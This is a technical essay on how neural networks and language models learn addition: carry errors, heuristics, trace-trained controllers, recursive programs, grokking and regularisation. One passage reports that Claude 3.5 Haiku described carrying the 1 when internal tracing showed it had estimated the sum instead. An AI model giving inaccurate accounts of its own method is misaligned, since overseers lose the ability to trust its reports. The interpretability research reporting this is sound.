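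*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the carry as a continuous quantity that the model rounds with some noise, which may cause carry errors. Suppose this quantity is the total of the digits to the right of a column, scaled so that a carry occurs at 1. In 4444 + 5555, the last three digits give 0.999, so nothing carries into the thousands, while in 4445 + 5555 they give exactly 1, so a 1 carries. Noise of 0.01 would make these two cases nearly impossible to tell apart, and each additional column that totals 9 makes the gap ten times smaller. A carry stored this way would fail in columns that total 9 or 10, which is where Bie and colleagues found most of the carry errors.

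### Can a set of heuristics be exact?

A combination of heuristics can give exact sums for numbers of limited size. An exact last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 always determine the right sum, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. In Anthropic's example, 95 is the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5. There are only a million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and enough heuristics could give the right answer for every pair.

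Such a set is hard to extend to longer numbers. To find a 100-digit sum by combining its last digit with an estimate, a model would need an estimate accurate to almost 100 digits, which is as hard to compute as the sum itself. Detectors for remainders have a similar limit, because a model that represents a number only by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100 cannot distinguish 7 from 107.

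The eight-entry table for binary addition is also a list of special cases. It is exact at every length because it covers every combination of two digits and a carry, and the same table applies in every column. A set of heuristics would amount to the same rule if it worked on single columns, covered every combination, and passed the carry on reliably. The single-pass studies neither show that language models have such a set nor rule it out. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

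### Research theorems and unreliable sums

By late 2026, AI systems were proving research theorems. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. Yet on their test of easy questions, the best models scored 96–98% on single tries but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently.

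That figure is higher than one would expect if errors were spread evenly. Consistency required 16 right answers to a group of four related questions, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would manage that only 61% of the time. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain questions. Only 12 of the 544 questions are basic arithmetic, so the test mainly measures other skills. Individual human answers to the original version of each question were right 90.8% of the time.

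Proving theorems requires less reliability per attempt than addition does. A model can fail many times at a proof, because a computer can check each attempt and only one has to succeed. Someone who asks a model for a sum usually gets a single, unchecked answer.

A model's reliability at addition also depends on how it produces the answer. A model that answers in one pass, as in the bag-of-heuristics study, does something like mental arithmetic. Giving only the answer to a long sum is also hard, because the model has to start with the leading digit. Bie and colleagues tested models this way and found that, besides making carry errors, they often misaligned the two numbers by a few places. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

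GPT-5's mistakes were mostly shifts, and it did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. It reads digits in groups of three from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end, and the groups no longer match the place values. Index hints solve this same digit-matching problem for small transformers.

With written reasoning, a model can use as many passes as it needs, line up the columns, and record each carry in the text. This may be why GPT-6.1 Sol made so few errors in Mohsenvand's comparison. With a calculator or a program, the model only has to enter the numbers and copy the result correctly, so its success is almost no evidence of whether it has learned to add.

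Correct answers from a model that writes out its steps don't prove that it follows an exact rule either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports no earlier work showing that a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through problems in writing, uses a conventional algorithm internally. Researchers have read information about carries from models' internal states, but that work did not show that the models use it. A model's account of its method can also be wrong. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but their tracing had found that it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

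## What changes when the network sees the steps of the computation?

Most of the networks trained only on answers fail on some inputs, but Wei's cellular automaton, which was trained on every step, could add million-bit numbers. Other researchers have trained networks on intermediate steps in different forms, and how much the steps help depends on what they include.

### Four ways to teach 1 + 1

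In binary, 1 + 1 = 10. Training data for this sum can contain very different amounts of information:

| Training data | What the learner sees for 1 + 1 |
|---|---|
| Answers | The result, 10 |
| Traces | 26 steps, such as "read 1, write 1, move right" |
| Working with the carry written out | A line saying that the column gives 0 and carries 1, then a line for the next column |
| Program structure | A program "add" calls "add one column", then "shift left", then "add" again |

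The 26 steps come from the 11-state controller that Papazov and colleagues designed as a teacher for binary addition. The controller first places a marker below the left-hand 1 (steps 1 to 4). It then goes to the end of the right-hand number, erases the last digit, and moves left along the row below until it reaches the marker (steps 5 to 12). Because the erased digit and the digit above the marker are both 1, it writes 0, moves left, and writes 1 in the blank cell (steps 13 and 14). Finally, it shifts the marker, finds no more digits to add, and erases the plus sign and the marker (steps 15 to 26).

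The trace never shows the teacher's internal state, and without it many of the steps look inconsistent. The teacher reads a blank cell ten times in this trace and responds in four ways: it leaves the cell blank and moves left, leaves it blank and moves right, writes a plus sign and moves up, or writes 1 and moves down. The learner has to develop an internal state of its own to predict the right response.

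The learner also has to use that state to remember which digit the teacher erased. If the sum is 1 + 0 instead, the first three steps after the teacher erases the right-hand digit are the same as before, and only the fourth is different. The teacher crosses one more blank cell than there are digits in the right-hand number. The learner therefore has to remember the digit across at most 4 blank cells when it trains on three-digit numbers, but across 5,001 when it adds 5,000-digit numbers.

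### A controller built from matrices

Papazov and colleagues call their learner a differentiable finite-state transducer. It is a finite-state machine with output in which matrices of adjustable numbers take the place of the table. It works on an unlimited two-dimensional grid and sees one cell at a time. Its internal state h is a list of d numbers. Each symbol has its own matrices A, B and C, and the first of them updates the state when the controller reads the symbol $x_t$:

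$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}.$$

The other two matrices turn the old state into scores. The list $\hat{s}_t = B[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$ has a score for every symbol the controller could write, and the list $\hat{m}_t = C[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$ has one for every move (left, right, up, down or stop). The controller picks the highest-scoring symbol and the highest-scoring move.

The two-state machine for aligned digit pairs shows how matrices can replace a table. Write "no carry" as the column (1, 0) and "carry" as (0, 1). Then the updates are

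$$A[1,1] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A[0,1] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A[0,0] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix turns either state into "carry", the second leaves the state unchanged, and the third turns either state into "no carry". Trained matrices may look less simple, because infinitely many sets of weights implement the same rule. For any invertible matrix R, replacing the state h with Rh and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the controller's behavior unchanged in exact arithmetic.

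Training compares the scores with the teacher's actions over the T steps of a trace:

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{m}_t - m_t\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here $s_t$ has a 1 in the position of the symbol the teacher wrote and 0 everywhere else, and $m_t$ encodes the teacher's move in the same way. The loss has no term for the internal state. During training the learner always reads the symbols the teacher read, even after predicting a wrong action, so a mistake doesn't change the symbols it reads next.

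Because each update is a matrix multiplication, a computer can multiply all neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length. Shallow transformers can use the same method to combine blocks of columns.

### From three digits to five thousand

The best controllers made no errors up to the longest numbers tested:

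| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Weights | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

The tests at each length included ten random problems and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777…7 and 444…4. A controller passed only if every symbol it wrote and every move it made matched the teacher's. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes 15,012,991.

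The repeated digits are a good test of long carries because the teacher adds the digits of the right-hand number to the left-hand number one at a time. When both numbers consist of 5,000 binary 1s, adding the first digit starts a carry that crosses all 5,000 columns. The Neural GPU failed on this kind of problem.

The transducer's simple form is not essential. Papazov and colleagues also trained two standard recurrent networks on binary arithmetic, one with a plain tanh update and one with gates (a GRU). With the same numbers of traces, both reached 5,000 digits in addition and 1,000 in multiplication. All three models could keep track of a state, stored their working on a grid, and learned from traces.

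Papazov and colleagues added no noise to the gradients, weights or internal state, and did not move from easier problems to harder ones. The transducers' starting values were not random either, with every A set to the identity matrix, every B and C set to zero, and the initial state set to all 1s. The only randomness was in the choice and order of the training examples. A network that sees the steps can therefore learn to add 5,000-digit numbers without injected noise, though the experiments do not show whether noise would make training succeed more often.

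### A controller that runs other programs

Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller to follow programs written on the grid. The programs are Turing machines, which are finite-state controllers that read and write symbols on a one-row tape. Each instruction takes up one row of cells. For example, "in state 0, on reading 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes

1, blank, L, 0, S, 0, 0, R

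where the L and S between the first blank and the third 0 are codes for states 0 and 2, and the final 0 and R are the symbol to write and the move. The input is in the row below the program. The teacher for this task has 15 states and uses three movable bookmarks, which mark its place in the input and in the program so that it can jump between them.

A transducer with 4,335 weights was trained on 75 traces of this teacher running five programs on inputs of up to five symbols. It then ran all five correctly on inputs of 500 symbols, the longest tested. It also ran five new programs, including ones that copy or reverse a string. Copying took up to 15.3 million steps. Two of the training programs can vary in size, and the test also increased their size from 5 to 500, so the controller had to navigate a much larger table of instructions.

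Running an unseen program requires no new rule, because the controller still looks up the current instruction and carries it out. The five new programs test whether the controller learned to follow instructions in general or memorised the behaviour of the five it was trained on. Its success on them is strong evidence that it learned the general rule, but does not show that it could devise a new algorithm.

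### How reliable the recipe is

The figures above come from the best runs. For each arithmetic task, Papazov and colleagues tried nine learning-rate schedules, which determine how the size of the training steps changes over time. They used one seed for the main comparison. The number of runs that reached the longest tested length was:

| Task | Runs that reached the limit, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Binary addition | 5 |
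| Decimal addition | 5 |
| Binary multiplication | 3 |
| Decimal multiplication | 2 |

All nine binary adders got random 5,000-digit sums right, so only the tests with repeated digits exposed the four failures. Training for longer did not always help. In one run, the controller handled random sums of 5,000 digits after 200,000 training steps but only 1,258 digits after 300,000. It recovered by step 400,000. When the GRU reached 5,000 digits on random sums, it could handle only 526 on repeated digits, and it needed another 400,000 steps to reach 5,000 on those too.

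A variant called the Softmax transducer was harder to train. It restricts each column of its matrices to positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. In binary arithmetic it reached the limits in five of nine configurations for each task, but in decimal arithmetic it could not fit even very small training sets. Learning stopped because the probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, where the gradient almost vanishes.

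Small random samples can also leave out an action the learner needs. If no trace shows how the teacher responds to some combination of state and symbol, the learner has no direct evidence of that response. Papazov and colleagues have designed training sets that include every such combination, but have not yet trained networks on them.

### Programs that call themselves

Some earlier networks were trained on the structure of the program as well as its steps. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, has a library of named programs and a recurrent network that selects which one to call next. Its training traces list these calls and the points where each program returns. For addition, one program adds the digits in the current column and records any carry, and another moves to the next column.

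*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) changed the traces so that the programs call themselves. The addition program handles one column, shifts left and calls itself to do the rest, instead of repeating "add a column, shift left" within one long call. Every call resets the network's internal state to zero, so the state carries nothing over from previous columns. The network reads the carry from the grid, where the previous call wrote it.

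Both versions learned addition from 200 traces of numbers of up to three digits and could then add numbers of up to 5,000 digits. After training on just five one-digit sums, only the recursive version could add long numbers made up of those digit pairs.

Sorting showed a much larger difference. Cai and colleagues trained the network on 100 traces of bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. The training lists had at most two numbers. The partly recursive version calls itself after each pass through the list, and the fully recursive version also calls itself at each step within a pass.

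| Length of list | Ordinary traces | Partly recursive | Fully recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary traces also included every step of the sort, so training on the steps was not enough. Cai and colleagues suggest that the network depended on irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. The recursive version cannot count steps across calls because each call starts from the same blank state.

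This reset also makes it possible to prove that the network is correct. In the ordinary version, the internal state carries over from column to column, so a longer sum can put the network in a state that no shorter sum has produced. In the recursive version, each call takes a limited number of steps, and only a finite number of situations can arise within it. Cai and colleagues listed these situations for each task, built a set of problems that produces all of them, and checked that the trained network behaved correctly every time. If each call handles its column correctly and passes on the rest, a sum of any length is correct by induction.

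They proved in this way that their trained networks were exact for addition, quicksort, a variant of bubble sort, and topological sort, which orders the points of a graph so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. They describe these as the first such guarantees for a neural program. Some of the networks had trained on far fewer situations than the check covered, so they had generalised to the rest. The method requires someone to write the recursive program first, and it becomes impractical when there are too many possible inputs to list, as with images or speech.

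### Working written out as text

A transformer has no separate grid, but it can write its working as text. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, used a format in which every line is a copy of the previous one with a few small changes. In the working for 4324 + 139, the letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added:

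| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | The problem |
| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so carry 1; the answer so far is 3 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, no carry; the answer so far is 63 |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4, no carry; the answer so far is 463 |
| e+^ (0,4463) | Only the 4 is left; the answer so far is 4463 |
| 4463 | The answer |

This working shows the carry, which the learner has to infer from a grid trace. A long run of carries is no harder than a short one, because each line contains everything needed to write the next. The difficulty is copying long lines accurately, so Hou and colleagues used a transformer in which some attention heads look only at the nearest few symbols and the rest receive no position information. Earlier work had found this design good at copying.

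After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the transformer got 98% of 100-digit sums right. It got about 97% right when multiplying 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers. Several earlier studies had found that training on written working did little to improve accuracy on longer problems, so both the format of the working and how the model handles positions seem to matter. But a 100-digit sum takes about 100 lines of working, so 98% accuracy implies a mistake in about one line in 5,000. At that rate, the model would get only about 82% of 1,000-digit sums right, even if longer lines were no harder to copy.

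Hou and colleagues chose the name "Turing Programs" because the steps of any Turing machine can be written out in this form. They trained transformers on ten randomly generated machines, and the transformers predicted a single step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. They did not test whether errors would build up over many steps.

They also proved that a transformer-like program in RASP can run most Turing machines for a number of steps exponential in n, provided that no sequence of n symbols appears twice on the tape. The program finds its place by searching for the last n symbols it copied, so if those symbols appear more than once, the place is ambiguous. A number made of a thousand 1s breaks this condition, so the theorem does not cover the repeated-digit problems that exposed faulty grid controllers.

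### Forty examples for ten-bit addition

The proof in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* that infinitely wide networks can learn to add depends on giving the network each local rule separately. Each column of a binary sum needs four training examples, called templates:

- If the first number has a 1 and the second has a 0, write 1.
- If the first number has a 0 and the second has a 1, write 1.
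- If both have a 1, record a carry.
- If there is a carry, put a 1 in the next column of the second number.

For ten-bit numbers, this gives 40 examples, compared with $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The number of examples grows linearly with the number of bits, and so logarithmically with the number of possible inputs. The network applies the templates to all columns at once and repeats until no carries remain. For 1 + 1, the third template turns the pair of 1s into a carry in one step, and the result is 10 in binary.

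The encoding of the training examples makes them orthogonal, meaning that no two overlap. After training, the network's average output for a bit then has a simple form. Each matching template that sets the bit adds a positive weight $w^1$, and each non-matching template that would set it adds a weight $w^0$ that is zero or negative. If the bit should be 1, the average output is

$$\mu = w^1 + u\,w^0,$$

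where u is the number of non-matching templates that would set the same bit. In addition u is at most 1, and $w^1$ always outweighs a single $w^0$, so the average is positive. If the bit should be 0, no matching template sets it and the average is zero or below.

Rounding positive outputs to 1 and all others to 0 gives exact bits, so small errors do not build up from one step to the next. A single trained network can still be wrong, because its random initial weights move its output away from the average across networks. The method therefore averages the outputs of many networks before rounding to counter this randomness. The number of networks needed to be right on every input and at every step with high probability grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

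The same approach covers multiplication and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", from which one can build any program. But the proof is for numbers of a fixed length, and longer numbers need a larger input layer and new training. Back de Luca and colleagues trained networks on only one task, rearranging bits in lists of up to about 30. Each network had 50,000 hidden units. Addition and multiplication would have needed more networks than their computers could handle, so for those tasks they only calculated what the theory predicts.

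### Has the learner been handed the algorithm?

All of these methods require someone who already knows the algorithm, so one could object that the network merely copies it. In 2025, Papazov and colleagues made this criticism of Turing Programs, writing that showing the machine's state transitions was "effectively trivializing the task" because the transformer only has to memorise the given algorithm. The criticism applies even more strongly to the 40 templates, which are the rules of addition themselves, and to the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, whose traces name each part of the program.

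It applies less to the grid traces, though they still reveal a great deal. The trace for 1 + 1 has 26 labelled actions instead of a single answer, and the teacher has already chosen the method, the layout and the use of a marker. The learner has to work out the internal state. In most experiments, the learner's state had as many numbers as the teacher had states, which might have helped it further. But binary adders with 8, 14 and 17 numbers also reached 5,000 digits, and only the smallest, with 5, did not. Classical algorithms can also infer the hidden states of finite-state machines from their behaviour, and do so efficiently when the data can include any sequence of symbols.

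Some networks have learned without seeing the steps. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) trained controllers on similar tapes and grids with Q-learning, a reward-based method. Some of them generalised to test examples with many thousands of digits. The paper found that the main limit was what the controllers could learn, not the search for the right actions. But Papazov and colleagues note that this training needed carefully ordered problems and several changes to standard Q-learning, and that the controllers multiplied only by a single digit. Cai and colleagues add that performance on this multiplication task eventually broke down as the problems grew. Traces seem to make a good rule much easier to find, even if they are not always necessary.

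The methods that reveal the most of the computation do not do best on long inputs, so the traces alone cannot account for success there. The transformer trained with Turing Programs, which write out the carry, was already making mistakes at twice its training length. The network trained on ordinary bubble-sort traces, which show every swap, failed on lists of three. The grid controllers saw less of the computation but worked at more than a thousand times their training length. One likely reason is that they read one cell at a time and leave the rest of their work on the grid, so a longer number does not give them more to read at each step.

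The objection is right that these networks did not discover how to add. This limits the method's practical use, since anyone who can generate perfect traces could usually run the program that generates them. Papazov and colleagues have in mind cases where the learner can watch a skilled performer but nobody can inspect the performer's internal states, as when children learn by watching adults. But their networks learned from programs that, unlike people, never made mistakes or skipped steps.

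Still, copying short traces does not determine the rule for long numbers. A learner that ended up with the faulty 14-state adder would reproduce every training trace but stop at the fourth digit.

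## Which of the rules that fit the data does gradient descent choose?

Papazov and colleagues' correct adder and their faulty one fit every training trace equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its initial weights, how training updates them, and any extra terms in the loss.

### Networks with room for the faulty rule

Papazov and colleagues checked whether larger networks learn the faulty rules. Their Softmax transducers had an internal state of 22 or 33 numbers for binary addition and 64 or 96 for binary multiplication, large enough for either the correct or the faulty rule. They tried six configurations for each task, varying network size and the number of traces. Five of the six reached 5,000 digits in addition, and five reached 1,000 in multiplication, including on numbers that repeat a single digit. The faulty adder stops at the fourth digit, so these networks had not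 learned it.

Having more numbers than the teacher had states even seemed to help. Networks with only as many numbers as states failed to reach the limit in all three configurations for each task.

These runs rule out two wrong rules, along with any others that fail on the tested problems. All the runs set the initial weights in the same kind of way, so they provide little evidence about other initializations. Papazov and colleagues leave the source of the bias open. One possibility is that the starting values are alike for all the internal states, so training has to create every distinction. Nothing in the traces would lead it to distinguish "two digits so far" from "three digits so far", as the faulty adder does.

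### How internal states merge

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, a study of recurrent networks by van Rossem and Saxe, supports this idea. They examined how a network learns parity when it reads one bit at a time. The training set contained every sequence of up to 10 bits. The network's internal state after each sequence is a list of 100 numbers, and they treated each distinct list as one state of a machine.

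Early in training the machine had few states and gave random answers. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every sequence, which amounts to memorising the training set. At about the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until a finite machine remained and the network was right at every length tested. The argument for why they merge goes as follows:

1. The sequences 0110 and 1010 both contain an even number of 1s. Whatever bits come next, the right answer is the same for both.
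2. Suppose the network is right after 0110 but wrong after 1010. Its output varies smoothly with its internal state, so moving the state for 1010 towards the state for 0110 improves the answer. Gradient descent makes such moves because they lower the loss.
3. If the two states become identical, they stay identical after any further input, because the next state depends only on the present state and the next bit.
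4. Sequences that need different answers cannot share a state without raising the loss, so they stay apart.
5. Once enough states have merged, every new bit leads to a state that already exists. The tree has become a finite machine, and its behaviour is fixed for sequences of any length.

Van Rossem and Saxe also calculated when two nearby states merge completely. In their model, the squared distance between the states ends at

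$$\frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}.$$

B measures how much the right answers after the two sequences differ. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations in the training data and with how sharply the outputs respond to the distance. If the right answers always agree, B is 0, and the formula gives A when A is positive and 0 otherwise. The states therefore merge exactly when A is negative. For a network whose initial weights shrink distances by an average factor G < 1 at each step, this condition is roughly

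$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter sequence, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. With m = 8 and n = 0, the factor $G^{n-m}$ is 256 for G = 0.5 but only 2.3 for G = 0.9. Smaller initial weights and more data both make merging more likely.

In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same correct answers after every continuation, as the theory predicted. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the initial weights and the amount of data, every network fit its training set, but accuracy on sequences of 100 bits jumped from 50% to 100% once the initial weights were small enough and there was enough data. The initial weights therefore helped determine whether a network memorised a table or learned the rule. The theory includes no noise and no penalty on the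 weights, so gradient descent can produce this effect without either.

Some equivalent states never merged, and the finished machine had far more than the two states it needed. The extra states did no harm, because each behaved like "even" or "odd".

The same process would probably merge the four digit-counting states of the faulty adder, since they lead to the same actions in every continuation that short traces contain. This is an inference, because the theory covers only pairs of nearby states in a very flexible network. The process would also merge those states if the teacher actually stopped at the fourth digit and the traces were too short to show it. Merging favours machines with few distinct states, so it gives the right answer for addition, which needs few.

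Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on randomly generated finite-state tasks. But a transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in its hidden states, although it did in its attention patterns.

### Grokking and modular addition

Transformers can also memorise first and find a rule later. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small networks on part of the table for an operation such as modular addition. The networks quickly got every training entry right but did poorly on the missing entries for a long time, then rapidly became accurate on them.

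In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule inside one such network, which added numbers modulo 113. It works like a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, one can add 5 to 9 by turning the hand from 9 through five more hours, which leaves it at 2. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number k. Products of these values give the angle of the sum:

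$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is greatest when c is the right remainder.

With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour 0.998, so a tiny error could reverse their order. Using several values of k at once widens the gap. With k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for example, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbour about −2. Liu and Lu found waves of this kind beneath memorised errors. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so one can check such a network on all of them.

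Weight decay played an important part in these experiments. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where λ sets the strength of the shrinking. Once the network has memorised the training pairs, the gradient is nearly zero and the shrinking matters more. A memorised table needs weights for each pair separately, so it becomes more expensive as the training set grows. The clock rule uses the same few waves for every pair. Training can therefore reduce the weights while keeping the answers right by building up the waves and removing the table. Nanda and colleagues found that the waves developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only when the memorised part faded.

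Long training doesn't always end this way. The Decoder reported on work at Ohio State University and Carnegie Mellon University in which transformers trained far past memorisation learned both to compare things and to combine facts. Only the comparison skill worked on unseen examples. The researchers attributed the difference to the structure of the circuits the networks had formed.

### A simple rule can be the wrong one

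Merging and weight decay both favour simple solutions, but what counts as simple depends on the network. The talk abstract *Logical reasoning and Transformers* (Princeton PACM, 2023) describes a strong "minimal degree bias" in networks trained on logic tasks. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. Suppose $x_1$ is always +1 in training. Then $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ fit the data equally well, and a network with this bias learns $x_2$, which has the lower degree, even if the correct rule is $x_1x_2$.

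For addition, this bias could favour the shortcut. A column passes a carry on if its two digits differ, which in this notation is $(1 - a_ib_i)/2$. A carry that crosses k columns adds a term with k of these factors to the formula for the sum, and that term contains a product of 2k bits. If no training sum has a carry that crosses more than 20 columns, the terms for longer carries all equal zero on the training data, and dropping them lowers the degree without causing any training errors. A network that reads all the digits at once and has this bias would tend to drop them. This doesn't apply to a recurrent network that reads one column at a time, because its simplest rule has two states and works at every length.

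### The widest margin

For linear classifiers, mathematicians know exactly which solution gradient descent approaches. The usual loss, cross-entropy, equals $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ on a yes-or-no question, where z is the margin by which the score favours the right answer. This loss is never zero, so training continues even after the classifier gets every answer right.

Doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. As they grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. Further training therefore lowers the loss almost entirely by widening the smallest margin, and Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier.

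Convergence is very slow. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. If the bound reaches some value after a thousand steps, halving it takes a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. György and colleagues mention larger training steps as a possible remedy, but it is unclear whether these would work for language models.

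The boundary with the widest margin is also often the wrong one. György and colleagues returned to the rule "L is at least R" for two m-bit numbers and drew examples at random from the inputs closest to the exact boundary. Even then, the maximum-margin classifier needed exponentially more examples to become exact as m grew. In the natural exact solution, each bit has twice the weight of the one below it, so for 20-bit numbers the top bit has 524,288 times the weight of the lowest. The data have to determine these proportions because the preference for a wide margin does not produce them on its own.

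### Training that leaves an exact solution

Van den Broeck (2024) reported in *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* that further training degraded the transformer that began with an exact solution to Zhang and colleagues' logic problems, but gave no figures and said that the cause was not yet understood. If the exact solution had been at a minimum of the training loss, training would have stayed there.

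György and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which can fall even when no answer improves. A calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose the exact network gives the right answer a probability of 99% on every problem. In Zhang and colleagues' rules-first data, 93% of problems with 80 rules have the answer "true". If a change in the weights raises the score for "true" by a small amount δ on those problems, the average loss on them changes by about

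$$-0.01\,(0.93 - 0.07)\,\delta = -0.0086\,\delta.$$

Using the number of rules as a clue lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves the network towards using it. With this clue alone, the loss is lowest at a push of about 1.3, which is too small to overturn the exact network's margin of 4.6. But four such clues that all push towards the wrong answer would overturn it, and unusual problems may contain them.

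Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied the same problem in an LSTM. The network had to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. They built an LSTM by hand that counts correctly for every n, then trained others of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The longest training string had n = 21. The best trained network made correct predictions up to n = 72 but failed at 73, because its count drifted and it predicted the end of the string one symbol early.

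They also searched the weights around each network for the lowest value of several losses. The L2 penalty in the table adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Accuracy is the share of predictable symbols that the network with the lowest ordinary loss got right, for n up to 1,500.

| Search around | Ordinary loss | Accuracy | Loss with L2 penalty | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
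| Hand-built network | 0.358 | 100% | 37,200 | 3,920 |
| Best trained network | 0.358 | 77% | 42 | 5,880 |
| Best trained without early stopping | 0.357 | 65% | 58 | 5,870 |

The ordinary loss is nearly the same for all three networks, and it is lowest for the least accurate one. The L2 penalty is much lower for the trained networks because the hand-built one uses weights of 127 and above to hold its gates fully open or shut. In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as this penalty. It can therefore help a network find the clock rule, which is spread over a few shared waves, but hinder a counter that needs large weights to avoid leaking.

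Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started gradient descent from perfect networks on three such tasks. L1 is a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. The table shows how far the test loss was above its theoretical minimum:

| Task | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
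| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every network drifted away from the perfect solution, but those trained without a penalty drifted very little, and a slightly higher loss does not show that a network stopped counting correctly. These tasks also differ from addition because the length of each string is random. The frequencies in a finite sample never quite match the true ones, so a network can lower its training loss by fitting the sample's frequencies instead. Each sum has only one right answer, so an exact adder has no such frequencies to fit. Training could still move it away from exact addition if other clues correlate with the answer.

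### Shorter descriptions

Both groups propose replacing the usual penalties with description length. The aim is to minimise

$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with its help. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, summed over the data.

The first term measures how much information a weight contains, whatever its size. The code writes each weight as a fraction, using 2b + 1 bits for a numerator or denominator with b binary digits, plus one bit for the sign. The weight 127, or 127/1, takes 19 bits. The weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57 bits, though its square is more than 30 million times smaller than that of 127. A tiny but precise weight can store memorised data, and L1 and L2 hardly penalise it.

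Lan and colleagues found that the hand-built network had a shorter description than any other network they examined near it. They acknowledge that a less accurate network with an even shorter description could exist elsewhere.

This objective changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score well. They included a perfect network in the starting population. With description length as the objective, the search kept that network or found a smaller one that was nearly as good. On matched parentheses, for example, the final network's test loss was 0.1% above the minimum, compared with 7.5% for L1 and 10.7% for L2. These searches ran for up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, while the gradient-descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer.

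Starting the search at the exact rule shows only that the search stays there. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that this kind of search can find exact rules. The researchers evolved small networks for addition and several formal languages. Many reached 100% accuracy, and the networks were simple enough for the researchers to prove that this holds for any input sequence.

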